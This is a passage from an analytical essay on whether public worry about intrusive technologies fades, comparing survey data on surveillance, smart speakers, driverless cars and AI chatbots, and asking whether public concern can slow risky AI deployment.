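The policies in these experiments were imaginary, so readers may have assumed that a rule still in force after a year was working tolerably well. The experiments also measured anger, frustration and the feeling of losing freedom, but a driver can stop being angry about a speed limit and still vote to abolish it. *Why people reject new rules* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) reports the same decline in surveys about American seat-belt laws and Dutch speed limits, so the evidence for the effect does not come only from imaginary policies.

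Apart from the Trump study, all this research concerns restrictions, while the earlier cases mostly concern products. Rules can therefore become normal just as devices do. If the government banned some use of AI, much of the opposition to the ban might fade once it was in force, just as opposition to the product might have faded if it had been allowed. The evidence may even apply better to rules than to gadgets, because everybody has to live with a rule, while people who dislike smart speakers don't have to buy one. Facebook's News Feed was more like a smoking ban, since every member got it whether they wanted it or not.

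### Giving up without coming round

Draper and Turow's account of resignation begins with the same feeling of being stuck, but it predicts that people will go on disliking the situation and stop acting on their dislike, rather than rationalize and come to like it better. In Turow's surveys, 58% of American internet users counted as resigned in 2015, and 74% of adults did in 2022, so feeling stuck evidently does not make everyone rationalize. Meng and colleagues followed Chinese phone users for nine years, and most of them also became more worried while doing less about it.

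People who behave the same way can have very different reasons. Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) interviewed 71 people in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden for *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*. About half a dozen of the interviewees' remarks on company tracking show the range. Jenny, a young Swede, said of her phone, "there's nothing I can do", because she needed it for work. Sigrid, a young Estonian, said tracking didn't bother her much because the benefit was probably bigger than the harm. Marta, from Portugal, reasoned that companies could try to sell her things but that she had the last word. The researchers see Marta's reasoning as rationalization because it treats a choice about what to buy as control over the data. An adoption survey would count all three as users, but only Jenny would be likely to leave if she had a good alternative.

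One possible reason smokers come round to a ban while phone users only resign themselves to data collection is that a ban stays much the same after the first day. Data collection keeps growing, so people who have accepted one kind soon meet another. A ban also gives everyone in the pub cleaner air, whereas the benefits of tracking go largely to companies. Researchers could test these explanations by telling people that a company's data collection will never expand, or that it pays for something they value, and seeing whether they come to like it better.

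### Emergencies change some answers for a while

People may also accept an intrusion because they think a crisis calls for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments introduced phone apps that checked symptoms, enforced quarantine or warned people who had been near an infected person. In *Apps Against the Spread*, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020) asked about 1,000 people in each of Germany, the United States and China to judge ten imaginary such apps between June and August 2020. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in the United States. In all three countries, people liked apps that traced contacts better than apps that enforced quarantine. Germans and Americans preferred apps that collected anonymous data, while Chinese respondents preferred those that collected personalized data.

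Even during the pandemic, 15% to 21% of participants in Germany and the United States were unwilling to use any of the apps. In China, acceptance was unrelated to people's concerns or to the benefits they expected, which would be surprising if they were weighing concerns against benefits. Some Chinese cities already required a health code to pass checkpoints, so respondents may have been describing something they had to use anyway. The survey has no results from before the pandemic, so it can't show how much the emergency raised acceptance.

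*Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2021) reports survey results from before the pandemic as well as during it. Fresh samples of Americans, 6,676 people in all, answered the same four questions in June 2019, in May and June 2020, and in June 2021. None of the questions mentioned the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2020, people became more willing to accept medical researchers using fitness-tracker data and the use of social media posts to detect mental health problems. But they became less willing to let the government collect data on all Americans to look for possible terrorists. These changes persisted in 2021, by which time people had also become less accepting of DNA-testing companies sharing customers' data with the police.

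During the pandemic, Americans became more open to health uses of surveillance, which resembled what the emergency called for, but warier of the government. The pandemic therefore did not make them more tolerant of surveillance in general. The wariness may have come from the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which coincided with the 2020 survey. Party politics also played a part. Republicans and Democrats disagreed throughout, but the direction of their disagreement changed after the presidential election of November 2020.

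Terrorism had a stronger and shorter effect. In American polls collected in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 58% considered it excessive to increase surveillance to prevent terrorism in April 1995. In September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, 78% supported more surveillance of the internet. The polls asked different questions, so the size of the swing is uncertain, but Goetzen and colleagues cite research that also found a sharp rise in willingness to give up civil liberties for security. Opinion in that research later returned to roughly where it had been before the attacks.

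The public accepted broader surveillance only briefly after the September 11 attacks, but the powers created in that period took far longer to remove. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's power to wiretap, within seven weeks of the attacks. When the act came up for renewal in 2006, 57% of voters supported renewing it, but 75% of Americans in another poll thought wiretaps should still require a court order. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing how much phone and internet data the agency collected. Over half of Americans disapproved of this collection in the following months, and 70% opposed the surveillance of email in a poll that year. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, about 14 years after the attacks.

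A specific case could still bring back support for surveillance. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock the iPhone of a dead mass shooter, and just over half of Americans sided with the FBI. They may have found it easier to accept a search of one killer's phone than the collection of everybody's records.

### Growing up under surveillance

A common view is that people accept whatever surveillance they grew up with, and that those who have lived under a secret police stay suspicious for life. Deutsche Welle used the second idea to explain German hostility to Street View.

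Kalmus and colleagues had a good opportunity to test both. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, some born between 1946 and 1953 and the others between 1988 and 1995. The older Estonians had grown up under Soviet rule and the older Portuguese under a right-wing dictatorship, while Sweden was a democracy throughout. More than half of the older Estonians and Portuguese knew or had heard of someone who hid political or religious activities to avoid trouble, compared with 21% of the older Swedes.

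In all three countries, older people were more tolerant than younger people of the state monitoring online communication. Younger people were more tolerant of companies collecting their data. Their answers about companies fit the idea that people accept what they grew up with, since company tracking spread during their youth. But they may not keep this view as they age, and the age gap is reversed for state surveillance.

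Experience of state surveillance did not predict tolerance of surveillance by the state or by companies in any of the three countries. Trust in the authorities was a better predictor of tolerance of state surveillance, and people who used the internet confidently and in varied ways tended to be more tolerant of surveillance by companies. This is evidence against Deutsche Welle's explanation for Germany, though Germans may differ from Estonians and Portuguese.

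The researchers go further and propose that surviving a harsh regime makes people less critical of modern surveillance, because it seems mild by comparison. Their interviews offer some support. Nearly all the older Estonians regarded today's surveillance as neutral or even useful, although one of them, Hans, thought that control might be greater now than in Soviet times because "everything is on the computer". The survey does not support the claim, because people with more experience of a harsh regime were not more tolerant of surveillance. Older Swedes, who had no such past, also accepted state surveillance more readily than younger Swedes did.

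### Can a court change what people expect?

Under American law, people who grow used to surveillance could lose a right as well as their sense of alarm. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court applied it to FBI agents who had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. Justice Harlan proposed a two-part test. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood explain in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (2025) that courts still routinely apply this test. Police need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, only if they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy; otherwise the Fourth Amendment does not apply.

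Critics soon noticed that this reasoning could be circular, because the law protects the privacy people expect, and sensible people base their expectations on the law. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that police could enter any home without a warrant. Nobody would then expect privacy at home, so on a literal reading of the test, nobody would have a right to it. The Court said that judges in such a case should ask what people ought to be able to expect. A more realistic fear is that a government could introduce surveillance gradually, publicize it, and then point out that everyone is used to it.

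Many judges and scholars accepted that people's expectations of privacy would follow the law, but nobody had tested this before Kugler and Strahilevitz's *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*. The paper used *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court was about to decide whether police needed a warrant to search the phone of a person they had just arrested. Federal appeals courts had often allowed such searches without one. On June 25, 2014, the Court unanimously required a warrant, and the ruling led the evening news on two of the three big networks. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed about 700 Americans two weeks before the ruling, a new sample one week after it, and larger samples one and two years later. Respondents considered eight ways of searching a phone, such as reading Facebook messages, and eight physical searches.

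| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected privacy from phone searches (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Expectations about phones moved slightly toward the ruling but returned to their old level within a year. Expectations about physical searches, which the ruling did not cover, never changed significantly. Only people who said they had heard of the decision showed the initial shift, and they made up 40% of the sample a week later. A six-point rise across the whole sample therefore means a rise of about 15 points among them (6 ÷ 0.4). A year later, only 21% said they had heard of the decision. If it had still moved those people by 15 points, the average would have stayed about three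 points above its old level, so lower awareness could explain around half of the decline.

This is good evidence that a court ruling cannot easily change the public's expectations, but weaker evidence that expectations never erode. The ruling gave people more privacy, whereas critics of the test feared rulings that took it away. Respondents already thought two-thirds of the searches needed a warrant, which left less room for a rise than for a fall, as Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge. Most respondents had also never been arrested, so the ruling changed nothing in their daily lives, whereas Irish smokers experienced their new law every time they went to a pub.

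Some of the survey's other scores did fall. Respondents also rated how far eight other kinds of police surveillance would violate reasonable expectations of privacy. Between 2014 and 2016, the score fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for switching on someone's laptop camera remotely, from 2.67 to 2.47 for face recognition at a sports event, and from 3.26 to 3.07 for getting emails from an internet provider. None of the eight rose significantly. *Riley* can't have caused these falls, since its effect was in the opposite direction, but slow normalization would produce falls like these. Two years is too short to tell whether they were the start of a trend.

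Over a longer period, there is little sign that people come to find police methods less intrusive. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2025) compared new ratings of police methods with ratings from a 1993 study. According to slides the pair presented in January 2024, 118 Americans recruited online rated 15 of the old methods from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). They ranked the methods in a similar order to people 30 years earlier, and nearly all the significant changes in ratings were increases. The average for looking through bank records rose from 72 to 86, and for following a pedestrian in a police car from 33 to 59. The two samples differed, so the order is more reliable than the size of the changes.

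The only significant fall was for questioning someone on a sidewalk for ten minutes, from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that years of such stops and of media coverage may have made people used to them. They also mention *Terry v. Ohio*, the ruling that allowed police to stop and frisk people on suspicion, as a possible cause. The first explanation fits the dates better, because the Supreme Court decided *Terry* in 1968 and most of its influence should have come before 1993.

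Other people's opinions had a clearer effect than the courts. In an experiment with the same 118 participants, Jacobi and Jaeger described eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. For each case, participants read that 23%, 51%, 74% or 89% of society believed people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. Participants then rated the expectation of privacy themselves, and gave higher ratings when they had read that a majority believed in it. A majority of 51% raised ratings about as much as one of 89%, although a sample this small could miss a modest difference.

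Participants may have felt pressure to conform, but they may also have been reasoning sensibly. Whether people can expect privacy depends partly on what most people expect, so the percentages were relevant evidence. The experiment doesn't show that participants would have minded a search of their own data any more or less. If opinions about a technology work in a similar way, though, a poll in which a bare majority accepts it could persuade others to accept it too, even if much of that majority had only resigned themselves to it.

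## How fast acceptance shifts: the cases compared

The speed of a change in opinion is a clue to its cause, because people can begin to rationalize a new rule within days, while generational turnover takes decades. The table compares ten technologies, with intervals measured from the first alarm. A blank cell means that a figure is missing or unusable, not that there were no protests or rules.

| Technology | First alarm | Until protest faded | Until half of adults used it | Stated concern | Objection rate | Until binding rules |
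|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID (US) | 1990 | | | | Nearly half of Pacific Bell customers in 1998 | 2 years (Pennsylvania ruling) |
| Social media (US) | 2006 | 9 days (News Feed) | 5 years | Up, 2009–2010 (Canada) | 8% joined the protest group | 5 years (Facebook settlement), 19 years (Australian age limit) |
| Live location sharing (US) | 2009 | | Never so far (41%) | | Over a third of app users had turned tracking off | |
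| Street View (Germany) | 2010 | 13 years at most | | | 2.9% of households in 20 cities | Before launch |
| Camera glasses (US) | 2013 | | Never so far | | | |
| Smart speakers (US) | By 2017 | | Never so far (35%) | Up, 38% to 47% of owners | | About 6 years (Amazon settlement) |
| Nuclear power (US) | By 1979 | | Does not apply | Opposition to a local plant down, 63% to 53% | | Before launch |
| Modified food (Europe) | 1996 | Not by 2010 | | | | 2 years (approvals stopped) |
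| Driverless cars (US) | By 2016 | | Never so far (7%) | Down unevenly, 75% to 61% | | Before launch (California) |
| AI chatbots (US) | 2023 | | 3 years (49%) | Up, 38% to 52%, then flat | | |

The dates of first alarm are approximate, since somebody had usually complained before the first big protest or survey. The column on fading protest is nearly empty because hardly anyone records when people stop complaining. The 13 years for Street View is an upper limit. Google published almost no new pictures of Germany in that time, so people had little to protest about.

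Concern rose about social media, smart speakers and AI chatbots, which spread widely. It fell about driverless cars, which few people have ridden in, and local nuclear plants, which few people live near. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity reliably produced acceptance. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but one plausible reason is that companies tend to collect more data as a product spreads, whereas engineers and regulators often make dangerous machines safer.

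### Points per year

According to NPR and Edison Research, the share of smart speaker owners bothered by constant listening rose nine points in the five years to 2022, or 1.8 points a year. Ownership rose 19 points over the same period, or 3.8 points a year.

The figure of 1.8 points a year is rough. The 2022 survey questioned 1,190 owners, and if the 2017 survey was about as large, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 1.0 to 2.6. The rise may not have been steady either. MediaPost's *Smart Speaker Owners Worry About Too Much Listening* describes another Edison survey, of 812 owners, in which 51% were bothered. If Edison carried it out between 2017 and 2022, concern may have risen faster than 1.8 points a year and then fallen.

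| Measure | Change | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker owners bothered by listening | 38% to 47% | 2017–2022 | +1.8 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% to 52% | December 2022–June 2026 | +4.0 |
| San Francisco voters who support driverless taxis | 44% to 67% | September 2023–July 2025 | +12.5 |
| US drivers afraid of self-driving cars | 75% to 61% | 2016–2025 | −1.6 |
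| iPhone users who refuse Apple's tracking prompt | 84% to 62% | May 2021–early 2026 | −4.6 |
| Americans opposed to a local nuclear plant | 63% to 53% | 2001–2026 | −0.4 |
| Americans who support same-sex marriage | 11.6% to 59.2% | 1988–2016 | +1.7 |

The last row is a benchmark for what counts as fast. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 187 from election studies, and found that no attitude had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. Opinion on most subjects barely moves. For example, 48.9% of Americans in 1972 thought abortion should be legal for a poor woman who could not afford more children, compared with 43.9% in 2016.

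Several of the technology figures are higher than 1.7 points a year, but they cover much shorter periods. Rosenfeld counted only questions that pollsters had asked at least three times over at least ten years. A short series can make a brief jump look like a trend. Nearly all of the rise in concern about AI came within eight months, and a series that began in August 2023 would have shown no change.

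Rosenfeld's ten-year rule also left out some questions about things that were changing. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of the Vietnam War rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, or 4.3 points a year, but the war had changed too. Similarly, people asked about AI in 2022 and 2026 were judging different products, so their answers could change quickly even if their values didn't.

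### How much generational turnover can explain

CivicScience's *How Location Sharing Is Shaping Connectivity Among Americans* found that 65% of adults under 30 share their location, compared with 24% of those 55 and over. If nobody changed their habits, how quickly could this 41-point gap raise the national figure as younger adults replace older ones?

How fast acceptance shifts depends on how fast new adults replace old ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) implies that the country had 269.8 million adults in July 2025, including 31.9 million aged 18 to 24. That is about 4.6 million people for each year of age, so new adults make up about 1.7% of the adult population each year. *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote* (Stetkiewicz and Searles) gives a similar rate, with close to 8.5 million people reaching voting age between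 the 2024 and 2026 elections, or about 1.6% of adults a year. Deaths are fewer, at about 3.09 million in 2025, equal to 1.1% of the adult population (Tsai, *Provisional Data*, 2026).

Multiplying the 41-point gap by 1.7% gives 0.7 points a year, and even a replacement rate of 2% would give only 0.8. Calculating the effects of new adults and deaths separately gives a slightly lower figure of 0.6 points a year. The share of new adults who share their location is 24 points above the national average of 41%, which adds 0.4 points a year (24 × 0.017). Among people who die, it is 17 points below the average, which adds another 0.2 (17 × 0.011). At 0.6 points a year, location sharing would take about 15 years to reach half of all adults.

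Location sharing has grown much faster. In May 2013, Pew Research Center found that 7% of adults checked in or shared their location with friends through services such as Foursquare. Even if CivicScience asked its question as late as December 2026, the rise to 41% would average 2.5 points a year, about four times what turnover could produce. The surveys' questions differed, which may account for some of the rise, but most of it must have come from people who changed their behavior, many of them after buying their first smartphone.

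Turnover may contribute even less than 0.6 points. In the CivicScience data, 45% of Millennials and 42% of Gen X share their location, so the big drop is between the youngest group and Millennials. If people share their location with friends during their twenties and stop when they settle down, new adults will do little to raise the total.

By the same arithmetic, even if every new adult accepted a technology and everyone who died had rejected it, turnover would move the American total by no more than about 1.7 points a year. Turnover therefore can't explain the 14-point jump in concern about AI, and San Francisco's 23-point swing on driverless taxis was also far too fast for ordinary turnover. Support for same-sex marriage rose at about this maximum rate, but the generations were never so completely divided, so turnover can't be the only cause. Lee and Mutz (2018) also conclude in *Changing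 Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* that the change was too rapid for that.

Opinion can also move in the opposite direction from the one generational turnover would predict. In *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2012) used more than three million responses to an online marketing survey, collected over eight years, to measure how often people refused to reveal their income. The refusal rate rose, even though older people refused more often and the arrival of younger adults should have lowered it. The gap between old and young also widened. Goldfarb and Tucker attribute these trends partly to people coming to see privacy as relevant in more situations. Because they measured refusals rather than stated feelings, their study is better evidence than most that concern about privacy does not simply fade.

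### Two models of the pattern

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is an American think tank that warns against basing rules on hypothetical harms. In ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn argue that fear of a new technology rises and falls in a regular pattern. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) lists four stages. In the first, the product has not yet spread and few people worry. In the second, privacy campaigners raise the alarm, and the media and politicians amplify it. In the third, fear declines as people use the product and see its benefits. By the fourth, most of the public no longer fears it. ITIF's examples begin with Kodak's portable camera of 1888.

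News Feed fits this model well, since the protest was over within days and its founder later changed his mind. Smart speakers don't fit, because owners became more likely to be bothered as the devices spread. Driverless cars don't fit the first stage, because about three-quarters of drivers were afraid of them in 2016, when hardly anyone had ridden in one. (They are a less fair test, since the model is about privacy.)

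Castro and McQuinn also say that fears fade because the predicted harm never appears. That can't be the only reason fears faded about caller ID, News Feed and Street View, because companies changed those products after protests.

ITIF's evidence for falling concern is thin. Its *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* reports that 52% of Americans worried in 2004 about how much information supermarkets collected, while only 32% in 2016 found it unacceptable to trade data for discounts through a loyalty card. But the first figure measures concern and the second measures acceptance. The article's more relevant comparison is that 15% of people in 2005 agreed with employers using cameras to catch thieves, compared with 54% in 2016, though ITIF concedes that the surveys used different methods. For radio tags on goods, *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) charts the number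 of articles about privacy, which measures journalists' interest rather than public concern.

More seriously, the model has no timetable. If people are still worried after ten years, its defenders can say the panic has yet to deflate. ITIF did make one testable forecast, that if Pew repeated its survey in a few years, people would be less concerned about newer technologies such as smart thermostats and devices that monitor driving for insurers.

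Technology Liberation Front's sympathetic review, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), notes that the study avoids specifying which privacy harms would be serious enough to justify a panic. Without such a standard, no one can use the model to tell a false alarm from a justified one at the time. The ten cases give no sign that panic cycles are speeding up, although an earlier post on the same blog, *Techno-Panic Cycles and How the Latest Privacy Scare Fits In* (2011), suggested that they were. The News Feed protest of 2006 lasted nine days, while the share of adults concerned about AI has stayed at around half since 2023.

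*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) explains fading worry differently. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolled back down. In this cycle, a new technology alarms the public, especially parents. Politicians take up the cause but leave it to scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start over. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

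Radio is one of Orben's examples. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded from a study of hundreds of children that more than half were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. Orben suggests that many parents today would be delighted if radio dramas replaced their child's phone.

Orben's account predicts that worry about a technology will fade when a newer one appears, and that effective policy will come too late. Social media fits the second prediction, since Australia's age limit took effect 19 years after the News Feed protest. It fits the first badly, because the limit came three years after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots should have drawn attention away from social media. People also kept fearing nuclear power through decades of newer inventions, though Orben is mainly concerned with children's media. And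 rules do not always come late. A 1954 book by the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham helped bring about restrictions on comic books, but adolescent aggression remained a problem, probably because lawmakers had picked the wrong cause.

The two models have opposite policy implications. If people calm down because they learn that a product is harmless, governments can safely wait. If people are merely distracted, waiting is risky because a harmful technology may be hard to remove by the time there is enough evidence. Orben therefore suggests making early decisions, monitoring the results and correcting mistakes. Reminding people of the original objection would help show which model fits a given case, because the reminder should renew their worry only if they had been distracted.

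### What separates quick cases from slow ones

News Feed was among the fastest of these cases to gain acceptance, and genetically modified food was among the slowest. Facebook members soon saw what the feed did for them, and no other site had all their friends, whereas European shoppers gained little from modified soybeans and could easily eat something else. A ready substitute makes it easier to keep objecting, as cheap gas may have done for American opponents of nuclear energy in 2016. When there is no substitute, use spreads quickly, but people may not come to accept the technology, as with China's "super apps".

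Letting people opt out easily can end a public dispute without changing anyone's mind, as blurring houses may have done for Street View. At ITIF's launch event, one panelist said that market forces would fix privacy problems in the private sector but could not do so in government. Market forces can fix these problems only if the people affected are customers who can leave, unlike a passerby filmed by someone's glasses.

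People also accept a technology more easily when they do not bear the harm. In a CivicScience poll of adults, nearly seven in ten said it was okay for parents to track their children's location, but the poll did not include the children. The Mott Poll (2026), a survey of American parents, suggests that some families track grown-up children by default and never discuss it. Parents were more likely to track daughters than sons.

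People are also warier when they have less control over who sees their data. Sharing location with a partner or friend is common. But after Instagram introduced a map of users' locations, CivicScience's *3 Things to Know* found that 61% of social media users were "not at all" comfortable with real-time location sharing on such platforms. Instagram's map was opt-in and let people choose who could see them, so much of the discomfort may have been about the company or mistakes in the settings.

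A dramatic accident can raise fear within months, as Elaine Herzberg's death seems to have done, but its effects last longer when it leads to a law, as Fukushima did in Germany.

These explanations fit the ten technologies in the table, but ten cases are too few to test them, since five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Several factors also tend to occur together. Genetically modified food, for instance, had little visible benefit and a ready substitute, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered more.

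### The products nobody surveys

Pollsters mostly ask about products people can buy and usually stop asking when a company withdraws one, so nobody learns whether concern about it would have faded. In 2015, after Google Glass had been withdrawn, an ITIF study reported that seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns. ITIF treats the figure as an example of needless fear slowing a useful invention, but it could equally show that people correctly judged a product they did not want.

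This gap makes fading concern look more common than it is. Suppose 20 technologies cause alarm, and concern fades for eight of them and persists for 12. If seven of the eight stay on sale but only three of the 12 do, someone who later studies the ten technologies still on sale will find that concern faded in 70% of cases, although the true figure is 40%.

Some broad claims about false alarms have this flaw. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on psychologists' fear of technology, says that early concerns repeatedly turn out to be exaggerated as a technology reaches mass adoption. That comparison leaves out technologies that never reached mass adoption, perhaps because the concerns were justified. ITIF's historical cases, such as the portable camera, the transistor and radio tags, are also mostly technologies that became widely used.

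The timing of surveys creates a similar problem. Journalists and pollsters are most interested in a technology when alarm about it is near its peak, so a later survey is likely to find less alarm even if nothing important has changed. Gaps between surveys also hide changes. Gallup stopped asking about local nuclear plants for 19 years, so its polls don't show how opposition moved after Fukushima.

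All ten cases in the table were famous enough to leave a record, so the table omits products that companies dropped quietly after a few complaints and intrusive products that nobody protested against. A fairer count would start from a list that researchers drew up before they knew the outcomes. For example, they could take every product that a newspaper criticized as intrusive in a given year and survey the public regularly about each one, whether or not it stayed on sale.

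## Can public concern slow risky AI deployment?

In autumn 2026 most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, but Congress had not passed a law to make them. Many people still count on public concern as a brake on dangerous deployments. Their argument has five premises:

1. People are worried.
2. The worry lasts.
3. It turns into purchases, votes, laws or lawsuits.
4. These hit the dangerous use of AI.
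5. They come before the harm is irreversible.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given that those above it were true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is an illustration, and there is much better evidence that people are worried than that their worry has the effects it is supposed to have. Concern can also do some good without stopping anything, for example by making a company test a product for longer.

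### What Americans asked for

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

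In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

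People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI should slow down, so these majorities might shrink if slowing down required a sacrifice. Most people still favored caution when pollsters mentioned some downsides. Quinnipiac's question on standards told respondents that development might slow. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But neither question mentioned a personal sacrifice, such as paying more for a chatbot or waiting longer for a new drug. Turow's supermarket shoppers changed their answers once interviewers described the deal in detail, and people might also change theirs if asked about a specific AI law.

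People also worry about different things. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Others worry mainly about jobs. A large majority can therefore agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing on what to restrict.

### Why the worry might fade

Americans already wanted caution before the incidents and warnings of summer 2026. In a poll reported by Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% preferred that companies take their time and avoid mistakes with AI, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Early in 2026, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but together with Pew's figures, which have barely moved since 2023, the polls suggest that the worry has lasted at least three years.

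In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Rhee and Selinger (2021) cite experiments in moral psychology as evidence that people typically come to favor surveillance once it is widespread, which is a reason to expect concern about it to fade. They warn that if this happens often enough, it can put society on a slippery slope toward less privacy and weaker civil liberties. For example, people who approve of cameras in shops are unlikely to demand rules against them, and adding face recognition may then seem like a small step.

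"Typically" is too strong for many of the technologies people have protested against. Smart speaker owners became more likely to say the listening bothered them, and most of the Chinese phone users whom Meng and colleagues followed became more worried over nine years. But those phone users largely stopped trying to protect themselves. Resignation can weaken the demand for rules even when people haven't come to like the technology. Rhee and Selinger could therefore be right about the consequences for regulation even if they are wrong about how people feel.

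Defenders of new technology reply that fading fear may be a sign of learning. If people have used something for years and nothing terrible has happened, they have good reason to relax, and a government would be wrong to keep acting on the old fear. This is roughly how the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation explains its "privacy panic cycle". The argument is sound for some harms but not others, because how much people can learn from years without harm depends on how often the harm would happen if the technology really were dangerous.

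### What five quiet years can teach

Suppose someone thinks an AI system's chance of causing a disaster in any given year is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. Five years then pass without a disaster. If the true figure is 2%, the chance of this is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. This outcome was likely either way, so it is weak evidence about which figure is right. The person's confidence in the 2% figure should fall from 50% to 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.995), or about 48%. It would take about 114 years without a disaster to reduce it to 10%.

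The table compares this disaster with two other kinds of event. In each row the dangerous system is 20 times as likely as the safe one to cause the event, and the person starts out undecided.

| Event | Yearly chance if the system is dangerous | Yearly chance if it is safe | Belief that it is dangerous after five years without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 2% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Near miss | 20% | 1% | 26% |
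| Frequent harm | 60% | 3% | 1% |

Five years without incident almost rule out a frequent harm. If caller ID had regularly led to violence, people would have found out quickly, so most of those who stopped worrying about it had good reason to. But five years without a disaster are little evidence that an AI system won't cause a rare one. If public alarm halves in that time, nearly all of the fall must come from something other than evidence.

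The space shuttle is a real example. In an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, but those flights gave little reason to worry less. Someone who initially thought the two extremes equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right.

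The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same. Engineers may use quiet years to fix faults, which would justify more calm. But companies may also replace the system with a more powerful one every few months, so that the old system's safe record is weak evidence about the new one. If the percentages apply to each company's system, and 50 companies ran such systems with independent risks, five quiet years would amount to 250 years of experience, and belief in the 2% figure would fall below 1%. The reply about learning is therefore stronger for accidents that could happen separately in many places than for a single failure in one leading company's most capable model.

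### From worry to purchases, lawsuits and votes

So far, worried people have mostly kept using AI. In August 2026, 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about it, according to Rutgers University. Someone who cancels a subscription out of worry loses a useful tool and makes no noticeable difference to the company. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

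People usually can't sue until someone has been harmed, and lawsuits then take time. Apple, for example, settled a lawsuit over Siri's unwanted recordings more than five years after the 2019 scandal. That delay is tolerable when the harm is embarrassment that money can remedy.

Votes can work faster, but only if AI affects how people vote. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The staff were guessing, and they answered before the summer's incidents, but politicians act on such guesses. When Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asked Americans in September to name the country's biggest problem, 31% named an economic one.

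Voters who do care about AI have trouble choosing between the parties. In July, 51% told Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said they could trust neither.

Political scientists disagree about how much opinion affects policy, but most find that public attention matters. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting or the issue was prominent. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business lobbies usually get their way when voters pay little attention, and lose much of this advantage when voters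 start to care.

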